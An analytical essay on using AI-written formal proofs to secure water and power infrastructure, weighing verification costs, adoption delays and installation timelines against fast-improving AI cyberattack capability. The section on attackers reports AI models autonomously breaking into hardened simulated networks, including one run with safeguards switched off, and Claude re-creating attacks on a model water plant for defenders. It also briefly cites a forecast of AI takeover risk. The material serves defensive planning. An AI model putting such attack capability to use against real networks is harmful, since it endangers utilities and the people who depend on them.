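Estimates of the cost usually start with seL4, the kernel that protected DARPA's aircraft. Its proof took about 20 person-years for about 10,000 lines of code. A Strange Attractor extends this to larger programs using the little data there is on how proofs grow. Effort seems to rise in proportion to the length of the proof, the proof with the square of the length of the specification, and the specification in proportion to the code. A program of $n$ lines would then take this many person-years:

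$$P(n) = 20\left(\frac{n}{10{,}000}\right)^2$$

That gives 2,000 person-years for 100,000 lines and 200,000 for a million. Linux, with about 40 million lines, would take 320 million.

Verification effort could plausibly grow with the square of program size for a program like a kernel, whose parts all affect each other. A kernel has many rules that must always hold, such as two programs never owning the same piece of memory, and many operations that could break them. With 50 rules and 50 operations, there are 2,500 combinations to check, and doubling both makes 10,000. Ten unconnected programs of 10,000 lines each would avoid this problem and take 200 person-years in total, a tenth of what the formula gives for one program of 100,000 lines.

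The formula also limits what faster proving can achieve. If AI makes the work $s$ times faster, a budget of $B$ person-years is enough for a program of

$$n = 10{,}000\sqrt{\frac{sB}{20}}$$

lines. One estimate put the work that had gone into Linux by 2008 at 7,500 person-years. With that budget, engineers could verify about 194,000 lines without AI, 612,000 with a tenfold speed-up and 1.9 million with a hundredfold one. A Strange Attractor expected a speed-up of three to ten times over the next few years unless somebody made a major effort, and acknowledged that the cost figures came from a single project.

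### What AI proved in October and November

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with Theorem, a formal methods company, in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that looks for bugs by running small test programs on enormous numbers of altered inputs.

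The project turned those tests into specifications. If $T$ is a test program built from a library, the property to prove is roughly

$$\text{for every input } x \text{ smaller than 64 MB:}\quad T(x) \text{ exits normally}$$

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports proofs that 239 test programs exit normally, meaning they finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. Each proof covers every possible input, whereas a test tries one at a time.

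Anthropic's verification work is far larger in scale than earlier efforts. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports about 180 million lines of proof in total, with roughly 600,000 for a program of 18,000 machine instructions. Claude also found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that years of testing had missed, including a memory error in libexpat, a library that reads XML.

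"123 verified libraries" still overstates what was proved. A test program calls only some of a library's functions, and the proof doesn't cover the rest. The property is also weak, because a decompression library that always returned an empty file would satisfy it unless the test checked the contents. The proofs assume a single thread, no separately loaded code and hardware that works as described. They cover programs compiled for RISC-V, a family of chips much less common than the x86 chips in most servers.

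In two smaller parts of the project, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of the zlib compression method conforms to the published standard, and wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language with a proof that it follows a formal description of Python. Nobody could prove that the description matches the Python people use, so the researchers compared the two on 1.7 million random programs. The two gave the same result on 99.95% of them, and the remaining 850 or so were known edge cases.

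Other groups filled some of the gaps. A week later, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented the first published proof that covers an entire x86 program running on Linux. In November, *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) described how Google DeepMind's AI agents verified libsignal, the code that encrypts messages in Signal. The agents proved, for example, that a thief who steals a key cannot read earlier messages, and that the conversation becomes secret again some time after the theft. They wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof for the unmodified machine code.

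### Whether the quadratic estimate survives

These results make the seL4 formula useless for forecasting human labour, but they don't disprove the quadratic growth it describes. The OSS-Fuzz programs are small and separate, so they resemble the ten unconnected programs more than the single large one, and proving that a program doesn't crash takes much less work than the full correctness proof of seL4. The Signal proof is a closer comparison, but it covers only one program, which isn't enough to estimate a growth rate.

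If proof effort does grow with the square of program size for tightly connected software, computers will now do most of the extra work. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. If the cost of proofs falls at the same rate, a fixed budget will cover programs $\sqrt{13}$, or about 3.6, times as large each year. A budget that covers 100,000 lines would then cover over a million two years later. Benchmarks are tidier than real software, so the true rate may be lower.

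People still have to read whatever the checker accepts without proof. In the Signal project, this was about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of the processor. A careful reviewer reading 500 lines a day would need 52 working days. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficulty moves to the specification, the model and the choice of assumptions. They work for a company that sells verification, but Ammann expects the same.

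A verified controller needs more site-specific work than a verified library. The same description of an x86 chip works for every computer that uses one, but each waterworks has its own pumps, pipes and maximum inflow. AI can write the proof overnight, but someone still has to measure how long the pumps take to start.

### Why people left verified software on the shelf

Verified software protects nobody until people use it, and past experience is discouraging. Researchers spent about ten years developing miTLS, a verified version of the protocol that secures web connections, but most developers stayed with OpenSSL, which has no such proof. A Strange Attractor attributes this to the different commands that programs use to communicate with the two libraries. To switch, developers had to rewrite part of their own software.

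Other verified programs met similar obstacles. CompCert, a verified compiler, can produce slower code than rival compilers because nobody has proved all of their optimizations correct. Differences in coding style delayed Mozilla's adoption of a verified cryptography library. Each new feature also needs a new proof, and few developers know how to repair a broken proof.

The new methods remove several of these obstacles, because Anthropic and Google DeepMind proved properties of software that people already use. Signal's developers don't have to change a command or accept slower code. AI can also redo a proof after the software is updated, a task that used to require scarce experts.

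A proof about machine code applies only to the exact code that was verified. A substation may run a five-year-old version of the same library, compiled for another chip, which the proof doesn't cover. The bugs Claude found are useful to the substation's owner only once the owner installs the fixes, and A Strange Attractor notes that infrastructure operators are often extremely cautious about installing even critical fixes.

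The incentives to verify shared software are also poor, because the maintainers of a free library would bear most of the cost while all its users would benefit. Cheaper proofs only reduce this problem, because somebody still has to review the specification and keep it up to date. Funders such as ARIA can pay for the first version, but ARIA's programme ends in late 2027. Ammann lists future maintenance among the open questions, along with how verified components can reach working plants without losing the assurance that makes them valuable.

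### How long installation takes

The United States has roughly 150,000 public water systems, about 50,000 of which supply a community year-round, and around 55,000 electricity transmission substations. NIST's guide to securing operational technology gives control equipment a working life of 10 to 15 years, compared with three to five for office computers.

If utilities buy verified controllers only when the old ones wear out, and controllers last 15 years, they will replace about 7% each year. Even a perfect product available today would then reach only a third of sites in five years.

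Operators can deploy a firewall at the edge of the network faster because the old equipment stays in place. In an illustration with invented but plausible figures, a team that installs two firewalls a week would reach 100 water systems a year, and a hundred teams would reach all 50,000 in five years. At $5,000 per installation, this would cost $250 million, not counting development and later support. A national government could easily afford that, but a small utility that has to pay for its own firewall from customers' bills may decide to repair a leaking main instead.

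Certification adds a delay before any of this starts, and that delay is harder to shorten than the time it takes to produce a proof. A certificate could let inspectors skip some software tests, but they would still want to see the equipment run through a cold winter or a storm season, which AI can't speed up.

### How quickly attackers are improving

In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The institute then built harder simulations with advice from the National Cyber Security Centre. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models have solved the hardest of them.

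The Zero Energy network has stronger security than the earlier network, and its designers did not deliberately leave a way in. Both models broke in on every completed run without human help, whereas the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed on every attempt. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12. Its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. A model with a true success rate of 78% on this network would succeed 12 times in a row only about one time in 20, so luck is unlikely to explain much of the result.

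The test was easier than a real attack. No security team was watching, a mistake in the set-up gave the model a head start, and the institute had switched off the safeguards meant to stop the public from using the model this way. These differences give good reason to doubt that someone could break into a well-run power company for $50, but they are less reassuring for a small water company, which may have nobody watching either. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the NCSC urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments after the results.

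Despite its name, Zero Energy simulates an office network. The institute's test on an industrial control system is "Cooling Tower". Tech Jacks Solutions' *AI Safety News* reported in May that Claude Mythos had become the first model to complete it, in about three of ten attempts. With so few attempts, the true rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. But the result matters more for infrastructure than the 12 successes do, because attackers who enter an office network still have to learn how to affect the machinery.

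AI is also speeding up that step. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* describes work at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in which Claude re-created attacks on a model water treatment plant so defenders could study them. The laboratory estimated that this took three hours instead of several weeks. The researchers had given Claude some ready-made tools, which an outsider would first have to build.

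If attack costs fell 13-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI estimates for benchmarks, a $50 attempt would cost about $4 in a year and 30 cents in two. Trying all 50,000 community water systems once would cost $2.5 million today and about $15,000 in two years. This estimate crudely assumes that every attempt costs as much as the run against Zero Energy, but it suggests that computing costs will not hold attackers back for long.

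### When more investment helps the defender

Attackers and defenders are both getting much more capability for their money. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe ask which side gains when both invest more. They model the attacker's chance of success as a function of what each side invests. In their models of ground invasions and cyberattacks, growth in investment favours the attacker at first and the defender later.

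In an invasion where both armies are tiny, the invader may not be able to do much. With somewhat larger armies, the invader can find an unguarded stretch of border. Once the defender has enough soldiers to cover the whole border, further growth in both armies no longer opens gaps.

A simplified version of the cyberattack model works in a similar way. Suppose a program has $n$ flaws, and that each side independently finds any given flaw with probability $p$. The defender repairs a fraction $f$ of the flaws it finds. The attacker gets in with at least one flaw that the defender has not repaired, so the chance of a break-in is

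$$1 - \bigl(1 - p(1 - fp)\bigr)^n$$

For a program with 20 flaws, the results are:

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | All found flaws repaired | Nine in ten repaired | One in eight repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18% | 18% | 18% |
| 10% | 85% | 85% | 88% |
| 50% | 99.7% | 99.8% | Over 99.9% |
| 90% | 85% | 98% | Over 99.9% |
| 99% | 18% | 90% | Over 99.9% |

When the defender repairs everything, the first column of results rises and then falls, as Garfinkel and Dafoe expect. The fall depends on repairs, because the term $p(1-fp)$ grows with $p$ as long as $2fp$ is less than 1. If the defender repairs half or less of what it finds, better searching helps the attacker all the way to $p = 1$.

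AI models have quickly become much better at finding software flaws. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that models found under 20% of the flaws in one academic benchmark at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026. Repairs lag well behind. Only about one in eight of the flaws that Anthropic had disclosed by early November had a known patch, and utilities still have to install each patch. On these figures, attackers seem more likely to outpace the protection of infrastructure than to be outpaced by it.

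This supports half of Ammann's claim that bug-finding helps attackers about as much as defenders while proofs favour defenders. When infrastructure owners are slow to act, bug-finding may help attackers more than defenders.

A proof lowers $n$, the number of flaws that exist, but most of the benefit comes from removing the last few. If a system has 20 flaws, the attacker and defender each have a 50% chance ($p$) of finding any given one, and the defender repairs everything it finds, then the attacker has a 99.7% chance of finding a flaw the defender missed. If 14 of the flaws are memory errors and a proof removes them all, that chance falls only to 82%. With one flaw left, it is 25%. A small firewall with a complete specification therefore gains more from a proof than a large control system in which engineers can exclude only one kind of error.

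The tools for writing proofs also help attackers until the proof is finished and the fixed software is installed. An attempted proof fails where the program has a flaw, which is how Claude found hundreds of bugs in the OSS-Fuzz libraries. Anyone can download the same libraries and attempt the same proofs. A defender who publishes a verified version may also draw attention to the weakness in the old one, much as a patch does.

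### What could be ready in two, five and ten years

How much a country can protect in time depends on when the danger arrives, and forecasters disagree widely about when that will be. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the main method of training AI from human feedback, said in November 2026 that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, according to Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (2026). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked a panel about a different milestone, AI that outperforms nearly all professionals at mainly non-physical work. The median expert said 2050, assuming it happens this century. The panel answered in the spring, before the latest results in cyberattacks and proofs.

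For a rough schedule, suppose that each of the 50,000 community water systems needs only one verified firewall, that the firewall is certified and ready to install in one year, and that teams then install 10,000 a year, starting with the largest systems. Verified controllers are harder because engineers must model each plant. Suppose the first are ready in three years and utilities then install them over 15 years as old controllers wear out.

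| Share of community water systems with | After two years | After five years | After ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A verified firewall | 20% | 80% | 100% |
| A verified controller | 0% | 13% | 47% |

In two years, AI could probably verify most of the small libraries that a firewall needs. If the first 10,000 firewalls went to the largest water systems, which serve most of the population, they would protect the water of most Americans. That is a good result for a short programme, although large utilities often have many routes into their networks and would need more than one firewall. Attackers could also turn to the 40,000 smaller systems.

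After five years, the firewalls would leave few easy targets among water systems. Verified controllers would still be rare, though some could be running at plants with simple behaviour, and the first ones for parts of a power grid might be in use if the models proved accurate enough. The ten-year figures are the most speculative, because AI may by then have entirely changed how people build and run plants. On the assumed schedule, the last water system would get its verified controller after 18 years, longer than the roughly 14 years that rivals could wait in Dalrymple's model.

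The schedule depends most on how quickly the firewalls are installed. Neither row would change much even if proofs took no work. Doubling the number of teams would put the firewalls on 40% of systems after two years and on all of them after three and a half. A government could also pay utilities to replace controllers early, as some have paid drivers to scrap old cars, but this would also require engineers.

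If Christiano is right about the next three years, verified controllers will come too late for nearly every plant, and firewalls will reach only about 40% of water systems unless the work goes faster than assumed. Utilities could change passwords, install mechanical limits and practice running plants by hand much sooner. If the danger is decades away, utilities will have time to replace their equipment at least once. Purchasing rules matter in both cases, because a controller that a town buys in 2027 may still be running in 2040. The town could now require a controller that accepts only signed software, has a physical switch that blocks remote changes, and can run a verified monitor when one becomes available.
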